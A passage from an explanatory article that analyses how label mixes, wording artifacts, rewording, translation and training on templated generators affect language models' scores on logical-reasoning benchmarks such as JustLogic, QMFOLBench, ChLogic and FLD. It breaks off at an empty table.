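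But the subset also has a different mix of labels. The rule's published accuracy on each label implies that it fails on 97 True, 97 False and 20 Uncertain questions, or 214 in all. Uncertain is the correct answer to 35% of the full test but only 9% of this subset. Weaker models tend to overuse that answer. GPT-4o-mini gives it on 67.7% of the test questions, so it scores 94.3% on the Uncertain questions but only 25.3% on the True ones. A model that overuses Uncertain scores lower on any subset with few Uncertain questions, even if it uses no clues from the wording.

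The size of this effect can be estimated from the accuracies by label. Llama3-70B gets 54.9% of True, 40.1% of False and 96.2% of Uncertain questions right, so the new mix alone would give it

(97 × 54.9 + 97 × 40.1 + 20 × 96.2) / 214 = 52.1%

Its actual score was 49.1%. The label mix therefore accounts for about 12.5 of the 15.5 points it lost, and for about half of GPT-5.5's smaller loss. GPT-4o and the two smallest models in this comparison did slightly or much better than predicted. With 214 questions, each score has a standard error of about three points, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

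Chen and colleagues also note that GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B grows from 24.2 to 34.1 points once the clues are no longer useful. The label mix alone predicts a lead of 34.0 points.

On True and False questions, the rule fails only when a negated statement is True or a positive one is False. A reversed rule, which labels negated statements True and all others False, would therefore correctly answer 194 of the subset's 214 questions, or 91%, which is more than GPT-5.5 scored. Gururangan and colleagues warned about this in 2018, noting that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would turn "no" into a clue for the other two labels. Most conclusions in these questions are also negated, which may make the questions harder for a model that uses no clue.

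People scored 77.8% on questions where the rule fails and 73.0% overall, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people weren't using the rule. The study had 18 participants, who each answered seven questions from a pool of 42. The 77.8% figure fits 21 correct answers out of 27, on nine questions, which is too small a sample to show a five-point difference.

### Evidence from the models' mistakes

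A model's score on the questions a rule gets wrong doesn't show how often the model misses questions the rule gets right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies similar methods to models that look for errors in the work of AI agents, recommends counting those misses too. For Llama3-70B on JustLogic, the published percentages imply about 263 such misses, against 105 questions where the model is right and the rule is wrong. A model that relied heavily on the rule would have missed fewer of the questions the rule gets right.

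GPT-5.5 got 102 of the 683 True and False questions wrong, and its totals imply that it answered Uncertain on about 100 of them. The proposition occurs in the paragraph in all of these questions, so a model using the overlap clue would have ruled out Uncertain. GPT-5.5 evidently did not use that part of the rule, and its errors look more like failures to find a proof.

Chen and colleagues also gave two models each statement with a paragraph from a different item. The template clue remains in this test because the statement does not change. A model that relied on it could have scored well above 35%, the score for always answering Uncertain. The statement-only classifier scored 63.2%. GPT-4o-mini answered Uncertain every time and scored 35.0%, and Llama3-8B scored 37.0%, so neither seems to have made much use of the template. The test can't show whether they used the overlap clue, because correct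 reasoning and the overlap rule both lead to Uncertain when the paragraph does not match.

A more direct method is to change a clue without changing the correct answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes how NLI researchers had already used edited items to test whether models that see the premise ignore it. In JustLogic, one could put "The claim that … holds true" around every bare Uncertain statement and retest the models. If a model's answers changed from Uncertain to True, the template would be the cause.

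The clues can still do harm, because a model trained on JustLogic's public data could learn them. They also make a score of 75% less impressive, since a rule that does no reasoning gets 79.6%. Accuracy on the True and False questions alone is more useful for comparing models, though those questions still contain the negation clue.

### Testing models without the premises

Chen and colleagues introduced a different check to show that JustLogic measures reasoning and not world knowledge. They give a model the statement without the premises and tell it to answer from what it already knows. The prompt also contains a few example questions with answers. If the model's accuracy is close to chance, they call the benchmark independent of prior knowledge.

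| Benchmark | GPT-4 (%) | Llama3-70B (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| FOLIO | 40.0 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| ProofWriter | 37.0 | 24.7 | 33.3 |
| JustLogic | 33.7 | 39.0 | 33.3 |
| CLUTRR | 8.3 | 11.7 | 6.3 |

GPT-4 correctly answered about half of LogiQA 2.0's exam questions without the information that was supposed to decide them. Its lead over chance was much smaller on FOLIO. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who write questions tend to make the right answer agree with reality, and one of their examples from FOLIO is about which country won the most medals at the last Summer Olympics. Chance is a weak baseline for FOLIO's small margin because the most common label can be more frequent than one in three. Poliak and colleagues compared their classifiers with the most common label.

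The original prompt also told the models to expect roughly equal numbers of each answer. When Chen and colleagues removed that hint, GPT-4's distance from chance on JustLogic grew from 0.4 to 2.7 points. This was still smaller than its distance on FOLIO (9.6 points) and LogiQA 2.0 (25.4 points).

JustLogic passes the premise-free test, at least with GPT-4, but the trained classifier got 63.2% from its statements alone. GPT-4 relied on its existing knowledge. It would answer True to the statement that fertilizers improve soil, because they do, but the label is Uncertain. The classifier had no knowledge of soil, but it had learned from thousands of labelled examples that bare sentences are usually Uncertain. A chance-level score in the premise-free test therefore shows that a model's existing knowledge does not help, but the wording may still contain artifacts.

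Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found the same disagreement between prompted and trained models in tests of visual understanding. They gave Qwen2-7B, a language model, the text of the questions without the images. They split each test into parts, usually five, trained the model on all but one, and scored it on the remaining part. They repeated this for each part, so the model was never scored on a question it had trained on.

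Two of the benchmarks looked equally safe before training, when the model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, which come from templates, and 24.2% on MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that need the image. Training raised the first score by 13.6 points and the second by 5.4. VSI-Bench contains patterns that a model can learn, such as the answer "2" to more than half of its counting questions. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, but training Qwen2-7B on the questions hardly changed its score.

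Even a trained classifier that fails does not clear a benchmark. Brown and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because a stronger model might find more. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that some clues are invisible to any classifier that sees only one part of an item. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI, so that the pair determined the label:

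| Code word in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so one word alone gives no information about the label. A model can still answer every item correctly using only the two words together.

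Feng and colleagues found a weaker clue of this kind in the unaltered dataset. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise, which should be almost useless, raised its accuracy to 74.6%. For example, the word "camera" in a caption made a hypothesis about a crying boy more likely to be a contradiction, presumably because people tend to smile in photographs.

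JustLogic's overlap clue also depends on both the paragraph and the statement. A classifier given only the statement can learn about templates, but it cannot detect whether the paragraph contains the same proposition. Chen and colleagues could measure the overlap clue only because they had thought of it and written a rule for it. Anyone checking a templated benchmark needs both general-purpose classifiers and rules like this one, written for the way that benchmark's generator selects statements.

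### Telling a model not to reason

Chung and colleagues tried to measure how much their benchmark, DivLogicEval, depends on logic. They gave GPT-3.5 the whole question but asked it to answer "without performing any logical reasoning". If a benchmark requires logic, this instruction should lower the score.

| Benchmark | Ordinary prompt (%) | Told not to reason (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DivLogicEval | 32.2 | 28.6 |
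| ReClor | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| LogiQA2 | 51.9 | 53.2 |

Accuracy fell on DivLogicEval and rose on the two collections of exam questions. Chung and colleagues take this as evidence that DivLogicEval relies more on logic than the exams do. They admit that the drop is smaller than expected and suggest that the instruction reduces but doesn't eliminate a model's use of logic. Nobody can tell from the answers how closely GPT-3.5 followed the instruction.

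The changes are also small. If the two runs on DivLogicEval were independent samples of 900 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so a fall of 3.6 could be due to chance. The changes on ReClor and LogiQA2 are even smaller relative to their standard errors. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, but Chung and colleagues don't compare the two runs this way. Elsewhere they report that GPT-3.5 scored 29.6% on DivLogicEval without examples, only a point above its score when told not to reason. Their Circular and PartialCircular figures for this experiment don't help, because the two appear to be swapped for DivLogicEval.

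A more recent benchmark, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), includes a similar condition. It asks models to check whether written proofs contain errors, and also reports their accuracy when they only guess. Guessing made little difference to the accuracy of strong models but raised that of the weakest by a factor of two to ten. In one set, only 53 of the 300 proofs were wrong, so always answering "correct" would score 82%. A model can therefore score higher by guessing than by reasoning if its guesses favour the more common answer, even if the individual questions contain no clue.

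## Changing the words while keeping the logic

The two items in a reworded pair, such as the problems about Erin and Marta, differ only in their words. If a model gets only one of them right, the cause is either the wording or chance. Over many pairs, the gap in accuracy measures how much the wording affects a model's score. Vocabulary counts and KL divergences cannot measure this effect.

### Designing a fair comparison

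Someone has to check that the rewording kept the meaning. The premises should stay in the same order, because changing the order alone can lower a model's accuracy.

The versions should also be about equally long, though length may matter less than what the extra text contains. When Zheng and colleagues added about 600 tokens of filler to problems in their benchmark, QMFOLBench, the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-32B fell only from 76.7% to 75.7%. When they instead added 20 irrelevant rules, which take up about as much space, it fell to 50.4%.

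An average can hide changes in both directions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 pairs. It gets b = 60 pairs right only in the first wording and c = 50 right only in the second. Then

gap in accuracy = (b − c)/n = 1 point

share of pairs that change = (b + c)/n = 11%

standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n ≈ 1.0 point

The gap could easily be due to chance, although the wording seems to matter in one pair out of nine (about 11%). But many models generate text partly at random, so some answers would change even if the text stayed the same. Researchers can measure this by giving the model the first version twice. If 8% of the answers change between those two runs, most of the 11% is not due to wording.

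A real gap can arise because the model has trouble reading unfamiliar words or sentence patterns, or because its knowledge of the subject biases it towards or away from the label. The rewrite may also have changed the meaning, so that the label no longer fits. This last case is a fault in the test and gives no information about the model, but it looks the same as the others in a table of scores.

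### Early tests

In 2020, Clark and colleagues had crowd workers paraphrase RuleTaker's rules. A model trained on templated problems and some of the paraphrases did well on new paraphrases. The model could evidently learn the freer wording, but this doesn't show how it would handle a style of wording it hadn't been trained on. LogicNLI's robustness test varies the amount of irrelevant information rather than the wording.

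Sanyal and colleagues included logically equivalent rewrites in RobustLR and found that RoBERTa and T5, two models from 2019, performed inconsistently on them. These rewrites change the logical form, so they are not strictly reworded pairs. A model may process every word correctly and still fail on one because it misses an inference.

### One set of structures, four topics

QMFOLBench comes closer to the ideal design. Its 2,880 items consist of 720 logical problems, each in four versions about food, animals, a university and mathematics. The problems have chains of 5 to 20 rules and up to 20 irrelevant rules. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a reasoning model, chose the properties and wrote the sentences. The sentences were then translated back into logic, and a prover checked the label. The sentences follow similar patterns in every topic ("For every student, if …"), so the versions differ mostly in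 subject matter and vocabulary.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "High" and "None" are settings for how much GPT-5.4 reasons before it answers.

| Model | Food | Animals | University | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.75 | 98.75 | 99.86 | 98.75 |
| GPT-5.4-High | 97.50 | 96.81 | 98.19 | 97.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.56 | 92.22 | 92.92 | 93.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 93.47 | 95.42 | 96.67 | 77.92 |
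| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.61 | 77.78 | 84.72 | 79.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.75 | 78.89 | 79.72 | 67.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.89 | 64.44 | 65.42 | 60.14 |
| GPT-5.4-None | 57.50 | 59.86 | 61.25 | 62.64 |

The topic hardly matters for the two strongest models. Gemini made one mistake on the university problems and nine in each of the other topics. GPT-5.4-High made between 13 and 23 mistakes per topic. If the topics were independent samples, the standard error of a difference between two of its scores would be about 0.8 points, so the 1.4-point gap between the best and worst of its four topics could be due to chance.

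Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about six points higher on the university problems than on the rest, a difference of about three standard errors. Six of the eight models did best on that topic, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that models are more familiar with it. This is plausible, since rules about who may graduate resemble rules that universities publish. But all the models answered the same items, so clearer wording in the university problems could also explain the result.

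The 18.75-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.2-Think's university and mathematics scores is far too large to be chance. Mathematics accounts for 159 of its 263 mistakes. In about 121 of those 159, the model solved the same logical problem in all three other topics, so it could handle the logic. Unfamiliar wording is also an unlikely explanation, because the model wrote the sentences itself.

Zheng and colleagues read the answers and found that both DeepSeek models used mathematical knowledge that was not in the premises. One problem includes the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the model must judge the conclusion that no natural number is a Mersenne number. Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1, so they are odd. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think combined this fact with the premise and answered True. The label is Unknown because "multiple of 2" and "Mersenne number" are unconnected properties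 in the underlying formulas.

Zheng and colleagues count this as a failure to reason from the premises alone. But the model's argument is valid if the words have their usual meanings, and a mathematician might well give the same answer. The instructions for writing the items required independent properties, and these two are not independent. Translating the item back into logic can't reveal this flaw, because the prover again receives two bare symbols. The example therefore involves both outside knowledge and a rewrite that changed the problem.

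It is unknown how many of the 121 cases are like this, but someone could find out by checking whether the properties in each case are independent and rescoring the model on the cases where they are. The labels are at least predictable, since Gemini and GPT-5.4-High gave the expected answer on over 97% of the mathematics problems. To do that, they must usually have treated the mathematical terms as mere names.

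Turning on DeepSeek's reasoning mode widened the gap between university and mathematics, which was 12.2 points with the mode off. A longer chain of thought gives a model more opportunity to recall what a Mersenne number is.

The choice of topic also changes the ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 12 points on the university problems and trails it by one point on mathematics. A buyer comparing the two models would therefore reach opposite conclusions from a benchmark about students and one about numbers, even though both contain the same logic.

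### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call the content effect. The argument "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, but a reader may reject it because penguins cannot fly.

A 2026 competition tested AI systems for this effect using syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion, like the one about penguins). According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in the competition, the dataset has 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. A system that judges only the logic should do equally well in all four groups.

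Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), gives the scoring rule. The content effect (CE) is the average of two differences in accuracy, one between valid and invalid syllogisms and the other between plausible and implausible ones. Each difference is balanced with respect to the other feature. The final score is

combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Despite its name, CE is also affected by errors unrelated to content. Suppose a system accepts every valid syllogism and 10% of the invalid ones, whether or not they are plausible. The first difference is 10 points and the second is zero, so its CE is 5.

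In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model working alone judged English syllogisms with 98.43% accuracy and a CE of 2.13. It made four mistakes, which implies a test of about 255 syllogisms. It accepted two invalid arguments because their conclusions seemed reasonable, and rejected two valid ones, apparently because it had trouble with phrases such as "a number of". Its combined score was 45.74, against 100 for a system that turned each syllogism into a standard form and checked it with a conventional program. The scoring formula exaggerates small effects because the penalty rises most steeply just above zero.

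### Invented words and bare symbols

Invented words are a good way to separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of knowledge, because there are no facts about them for a model to draw on. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) generated sentences from formulas in two versions, one in plain English and one with vocabulary in the style of Lewis Carroll, such as "All raths are uffish." In the validity task, a model read three to five premises and picked out which of six conclusions followed, if any. An answer counted as correct only if the whole set was right.

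| Model | English (%) | Invented words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 87 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 76 | 81 |
| Phi-4 | 73 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 46 |
| Average of all ten models | 83.0 | 84.4 |

On average, models did slightly better with the invented words. The largest difference, for Phi-4, was about two standard errors, which is not unusual for the largest among ten models. In a second task, translating single sentences into formulas, models did slightly better with English, scoring 70.7% against 69.2%.

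This is a clear change from 2022, when invented nouns could reduce InstructGPT's accuracy to chance on PrOntoQA. The size of the improvement is uncertain because PrOntoQA and LogicSkills are different tests, but invented words alone no longer seem to be an obstacle.

Two things limit what this result shows. Each language has 300 validity problems, but Rabern and colleagues don't say whether the problems match one to one, so part of any difference may come from different problems. The English is also not very natural. It has 13 predicates and three names, and produces sentences such as "Every monkey kicked a human", so knowledge of the world helps little in either version. The comparison shows that models can cope with strange words, but not how they would handle the same logic in an insurance contract.

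Replacing English with symbols is a more drastic change. Chung and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the DivLogicEval questions both in words and as formulas. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| | In words (%) | In symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 32.2 | 39.1 |
| Three worked examples | 27.2 | 38.1 |

Without examples, the model scored 7.2 points above chance when the questions were in words and 14.1 when they were in symbols. The gap is about three standard errors even if we treat the two runs as independent samples of 900 questions. With three worked examples, the gap grew to almost 11 points, mainly because the examples lowered the score on the worded questions. Chung and colleagues attribute the loss to the odd way DivLogicEval joins unrelated sentences.

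That may be part of it, but the worded version is harder in other ways. A symbol such as A looks the same each time it appears. In the worded version, different sentences can stand for the same symbol, so a model first has to recognise that they mean the same thing. The worded question is also longer.

Some rewrites may change the logic. Chung and colleagues took the alternative sentences from inference datasets, which include pairs that contradict each other. Contradictory sentences are not always negations of each other, because both can be false. For example, "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is running", but both are false if the man is sitting and reading. If one sentence stands for the negation of the other, the worded problem no longer has quite the same logic as the formula.

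Most of the questions must still be readable, because four graduate students who had first shown that they could solve the symbolic kind averaged 86.7% on a sample of 60. GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, and Chung and colleagues give no symbolic scores for newer models, so the experiment does not show whether the gap still exists.

### English and Chinese versions

In *ChLogic*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed both the language and the style. Each problem appears once in English and in five Chinese versions: standard, natural written, colloquial, one with rhetorical questions, and one perturbed. Language models produced the sentences from fixed logical templates, and people decided which to accept. The General set has 3,000 items from 60 templates, and the Difficult set has 2,000 from 40. The tested models had to answer Yes or No to whether a conclusion followed.

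| Model and set | English | Standard | Written | Colloquial | Rhetorical | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, General | 99.1 | 95.7 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 97.0 |
| GLM-5.1, General | 98.3 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 78.9 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, Difficult | 96.1 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 69.4 | 85.2 |
| GLM-5.1, Difficult | 84.7 | 81.0 | 82.5 | 78.7 | 52.3 | 78.1 |
| Ministral-8B, Difficult | 68.6 | 64.6 | 77.1 | 72.4 | 49.3 | 72.6 |

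The table omits the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 78.3% on every version of the General set and 55% on every version of the Difficult set. A model that always gives the same answer would produce this pattern, and Zhou and colleagues note that Qwen3-0.6B's bias happens to match the mix of labels. Its scores are therefore a useful baseline for what a model can get without reading the problem. GLM-5.1, a 2026 model, scores 78.9% on the General set's rhetorical questions, only 0.6 percentage points above that baseline.

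Qwen3-32B's average score across the five Chinese versions is 4 points below its English score on the General set and almost 14 points below on the Difficult set. The type of Chinese matters as much as the change of language. On the Difficult set, GLM-5.1's score drops by under 4 points from English to standard Chinese, then by almost 29 more from standard to rhetorical Chinese. But Ministral-8B scores higher on three of the Chinese versions than in English.

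A rhetorical question often asserts the opposite of its literal wording. "How could anyone believe that?" means nobody could. Zhou and colleagues report that models tend to take such questions literally, and some scores fit this explanation. On problems about whether two formulas are equivalent, Ministral-8B scored 94.7% in English, 23.6% in standard Chinese and 8.0% with rhetorical questions. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so a model that scores 8% must be tracking the logic in some way but giving the wrong answer, probably because it misread the question.

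Whether models score higher in Chinese or English depends on the model and the test. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026), a study of how models' logic has changed over time, found that Qwen and LLaMA models generally did better on syllogisms in Chinese than in English, while Gemma models did better in English. The Chinese language alone therefore can't explain ChLogic's lower Chinese scores.

### When the rewrite changes the question

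Zhou and colleagues also translated the standard Chinese back into English and tested five models on it. On the General set, all five scored within one point of their results on the original English. The Chinese sentences must have kept the information the models needed, so the losses in standard Chinese on this set (3 to 12 points) come from reading Chinese.

The Difficult set gave a different result:

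| Model | Original English | Standard Chinese | Translated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 52.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.0 | 58.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.1 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 68.6 | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 63.0 |

The first and last columns are both in English and are supposed to express the same logic, yet GLM-5.1 scores almost 22 points lower in the last column and Qwen3-32B 17 points lower. Difficulty with Chinese can't explain this, so either the first translation or the second lost something. Many of these problems depend on the order of "every" and "some", which a translator can easily blur. For example, "Every guard watches some door" and "Some door is watched by every guard" use almost the same words but mean different things.

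Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that translation can alter or obscure information. Part of their main result, the gap between English and Chinese on the Difficult set, may therefore come from faulty rewrites. The rhetorical versions are at greater risk of undetected errors because they depart further from the template and the results include no back-translation test for them.

A fluent rewrite can also change the right answer even when the translation is correct, because people reading everyday English accept some inferences that are invalid in formal logic and reject some that are valid. From "It might be raining or snowing", most people conclude that it might be raining, but this inference is invalid in standard formal systems. The inference from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie" is valid in standard systems, but most people would reject it.

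Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models on 200 such problems in ten patterns. Four open reasoning models were nearly always right when logic and everyday judgement agreed, but leaned towards formal logic when the two disagreed. Their answers almost never matched everyday judgement on one formally valid pattern, in which a false statement implies anything. For example, since 2 + 2 is not 5, it follows that "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". The models accepted the everyday inference more often for sentences with "might … or". Telling them to judge by everyday standards only partly changed their answers.

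Some models without specific training in reasoning stayed closer to everyday judgement when they wrote out their steps. If a designer turns stiff formulas into idiomatic English but keeps the formal labels, such a model can lose points for reading the sentences as people do. A reasoning model that sticks to formal logic would lose fewer points, so the test would overstate the difference in their logical ability.

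### Effects in the strongest models

For the strongest models in these English tests, changing the words shifts measured accuracy by a point or two at most, in no consistent direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy varies by 1.1 points across QMFOLBench's topics and GPT-5.4-High's by 1.4, while o3 scores 99% with both ordinary and invented words. University topics are slightly easier than the others.

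These figures put a limit on one kind of distribution bias, since changing the mix of the same wordings can't move a model's score by more than the gap between its best and worst results. If a benchmark covered only one of QMFOLBench's four topics and its users cared about a mix of all four, the error would be at most 1.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18.75 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Think. A test only about students would overstate DeepSeek's accuracy on the mix, and one only about numbers would understate it.

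The effects may also be small because the problems are easy for some models. Models that score close to 100% can often still find the answer when a sentence is slightly awkward, but they might be more sensitive to wording on harder problems. Mid-range scores don't guarantee a large effect, though, since Qwen3-32B scored in that range and varied by only about five points across the topics.

Zhou and colleagues cite GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test that varies school maths problems, as part of the evidence that a high average can hide brittle reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in 18 current models, using 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across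 a family. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Much of that drop may come from requiring several correct answers at once. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. If a family requires four correct answers, the average of 85.8% is only 2.7 points lower than this, which leaves little for differences between variants to explain. The variants can also change the objects or the layout, so they don't test rewording alone. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence about logic in text. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, which makes failures more common than in everyday use.

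None of these experiments gives a current model the same problems both in the stock templates and in the varied English that people write, which is the comparison that would matter most for a benchmark like RuleTaker. QMFOLBench changes the subject but keeps similar sentence patterns, LogicSkills changes the vocabulary, and ChLogic has only one original English version of each problem. The small effects in the strongest models are therefore mainly effects of changing words, and replacing the templates themselves could have a larger effect.

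## What models learn from training on templated logic

The wording effects in the strongest models are small, but none of those tests involved a model known to have trained on problems from the same generator. A narrow benchmark is most misleading for a model that has, because the training and test problems share templates, a word list and the generator's sampling patterns. The model can raise its score by learning any of these or by learning to deduce conclusions, and the score alone doesn't show which it has learned.

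### Leaked items and a learned generator

Worries about training data usually concern leaked test items, whose answers a model can recall, but a model can also learn a benchmark's generator without seeing any test items. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) calls this domain-level contamination, where some training data comes from about the same distribution as the test, as with two random halves of one benchmark. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school maths questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may need several steps of reasoning to answer the next question, while the second may need only pattern completion.

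A newly generated test set reveals whether a model has memorized leaked test items, because recalled answers don't help with new ones. A model that has learned the generator's patterns can still go undetected, because the new items share the old ones' templates and patterns.

| What the model has learned | Original test items | New items, same generator | Similar logic, other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
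| Answers to leaked items | High score | Low score | Low score |
| The generator's templates and habits | High score | High score | Low score |
| Deduction | High score | High score | High score |

Suppose a model is 70% accurate under every phrasing. Training on a generator that only uses "If … then …" raises its accuracy to 95% on that phrasing and to 75% on all others. If that phrasing makes up 40% of the target language, overall accuracy on the target language rises from 70% to 83%, a gain of 13 points. A benchmark built with the same generator would show a gain of 25 points, even with a million new items.

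In LogicSkills, Rabern and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 100,000 examples of translating sentences into formulas, keeping the test items out of the training data. The model's translation accuracy rose from 8.3% to 95.0%. OpenAI o3, a far stronger model, averaged 95.3% on the same task across the benchmark's English and invented vocabularies. A reader who saw only these two scores would think the models equally good.

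The new skill did not help the small model judge whether conclusions follow, a task it hadn't practised, although those problems use sentences from the same generator. Its accuracy there rose from 36.7% to 39.7%, a change small enough to be chance on 300 questions. After joint training on translation and on building counterexamples, accuracy fell to 21.3%, mostly because the model kept the answer format of its training tasks and often never picked an option. Among the responses that did pick one, accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 37.7% before training.

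### Training on a single kind of puzzle

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. Their design allows about 10²⁴ eight-person puzzles, so a new test set will almost never repeat a training item. It allows so few two-person puzzles that only 200 were available for training, and a newly generated two-person test set might still contain puzzles that had leaked into the training data.

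They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then altered the training puzzles slightly. Their memorisation score is

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of them after the change, the score is 0.36. Scores were around 0.5 for eight-person puzzles. They were higher when the change affected the logic than when it affected only names, sentence order or other wording, so the models' answers mostly did not depend on the exact wording.

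Accuracy fell to almost zero when the puzzle was reworded so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models still treat knights as honest despite the new definition. A training set in which every knight tells the truth would teach the same habit.

Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes, even when the models were trained only on answers, without reasoning steps. The models had learned something reusable about these puzzles, but all sizes share one set of templates, so the improvement could come from learning either to reason or to exploit patterns in the templates.

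### FLD and varied phrasing

A direct test is to train models on two corpora that differ only in how varied their language is. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio et al., 2023) introduces a generator called FLD (Formal Logic Deduction) that can produce such corpora. It constructs proofs from the axioms of first-order logic, a small set of basic inference rules from which every other valid rule follows, whereas RuleTaker's proofs use only two rules, both about "if … then". FLD then picks a template for each formula and fills it with random content, such as "an Earthquake occurs".

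They trained T5 on 30,000 examples from one corpus, gave it 300 examples from the test corpus, and counted an answer as correct only if its proof was also correct. Each row below compares two training corpora, one without a feature and one with it, on a test that has the feature.

| Feature | Trained without it (%) | Trained with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied phrasing | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Irrelevant facts | 56.7 | 66.8 |
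| Complex formulas | 46.0 | 66.8 |

Varied phrasing in training raised scores by about one point, irrelevant facts by ten, and complex formulas by 21. Morishita and colleagues explain that a model has already read enough varied text to know that "A leads to B" can mean "If A, then B". People rarely spell out what a negated "or" implies, so the model has more to learn about that.

RuleTaker shows the same contrast more sharply. T5 trained on its stock templates scored 91.3% on the version that crowd workers had paraphrased, close to the 93.9% of T5 trained on the paraphrases. On FLD's plainly worded problems, however, the model trained on stock RuleTaker scored 34.2%, barely above the 31.0% of a T5 trained on neither. Its training carried over to new wording but helped very little with new inference rules. A model may therefore learn the particular logic its generator uses, rather than general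 deduction or the templates.

The 300 examples weaken the evidence about wording, because the model sees the test's phrasing in them before it is scored. The examples had little effect on the gap in logic, which makes that result more convincing. FLD's "varied" phrasing also comes from templates, though from a larger set of them.

Training on templated logic helped only slightly with proofs written by people. T5 fine-tuned on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with human-written proofs, got 36.8% of the proofs right on the easiest of the benchmark's three tasks. It got 39.4% when it was first trained on RuleTaker and 39.2% when it was first trained on FLD, so FLD's richer rules made no difference on this task.

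### FLD×2 and its 100,000 words

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on larger models in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, which introduces FLD×2. Its vocabulary is about 100,000 words from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, compared with about 15,000 in FLD and no more than 100 in RuleTaker. They used a large vocabulary to teach models that the content of a premise is arbitrary. A model trained on only a few words might learn to apply a rule to "Alice is kind" and not to anything else.

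FLD×2 also has more templates, and they nest. The formula F → G can become "If F, then G", "F leads to G" or "F results in G", and F and G each have templates of their own. With three templates for the rule and four for each part, there are 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 ways to write the formula. Morishita and colleagues found at least dozens of expressions per formula.

They trained Llama 3.1 on 100,000 examples from each corpus, using a method that limits forgetting, and tested it on 31 benchmarks. They excluded the training corpora from the tests because models often overfit to those corpora's surface and statistical cues. Training on FLD×2 raised the 70-billion-parameter model's average score from 60.0% to 64.4%. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model, including four versions of FLD×2 that each lack one feature. "Other" covers nine tests of common sense, reading and science.

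| Training corpus | Logic (%) | Other (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
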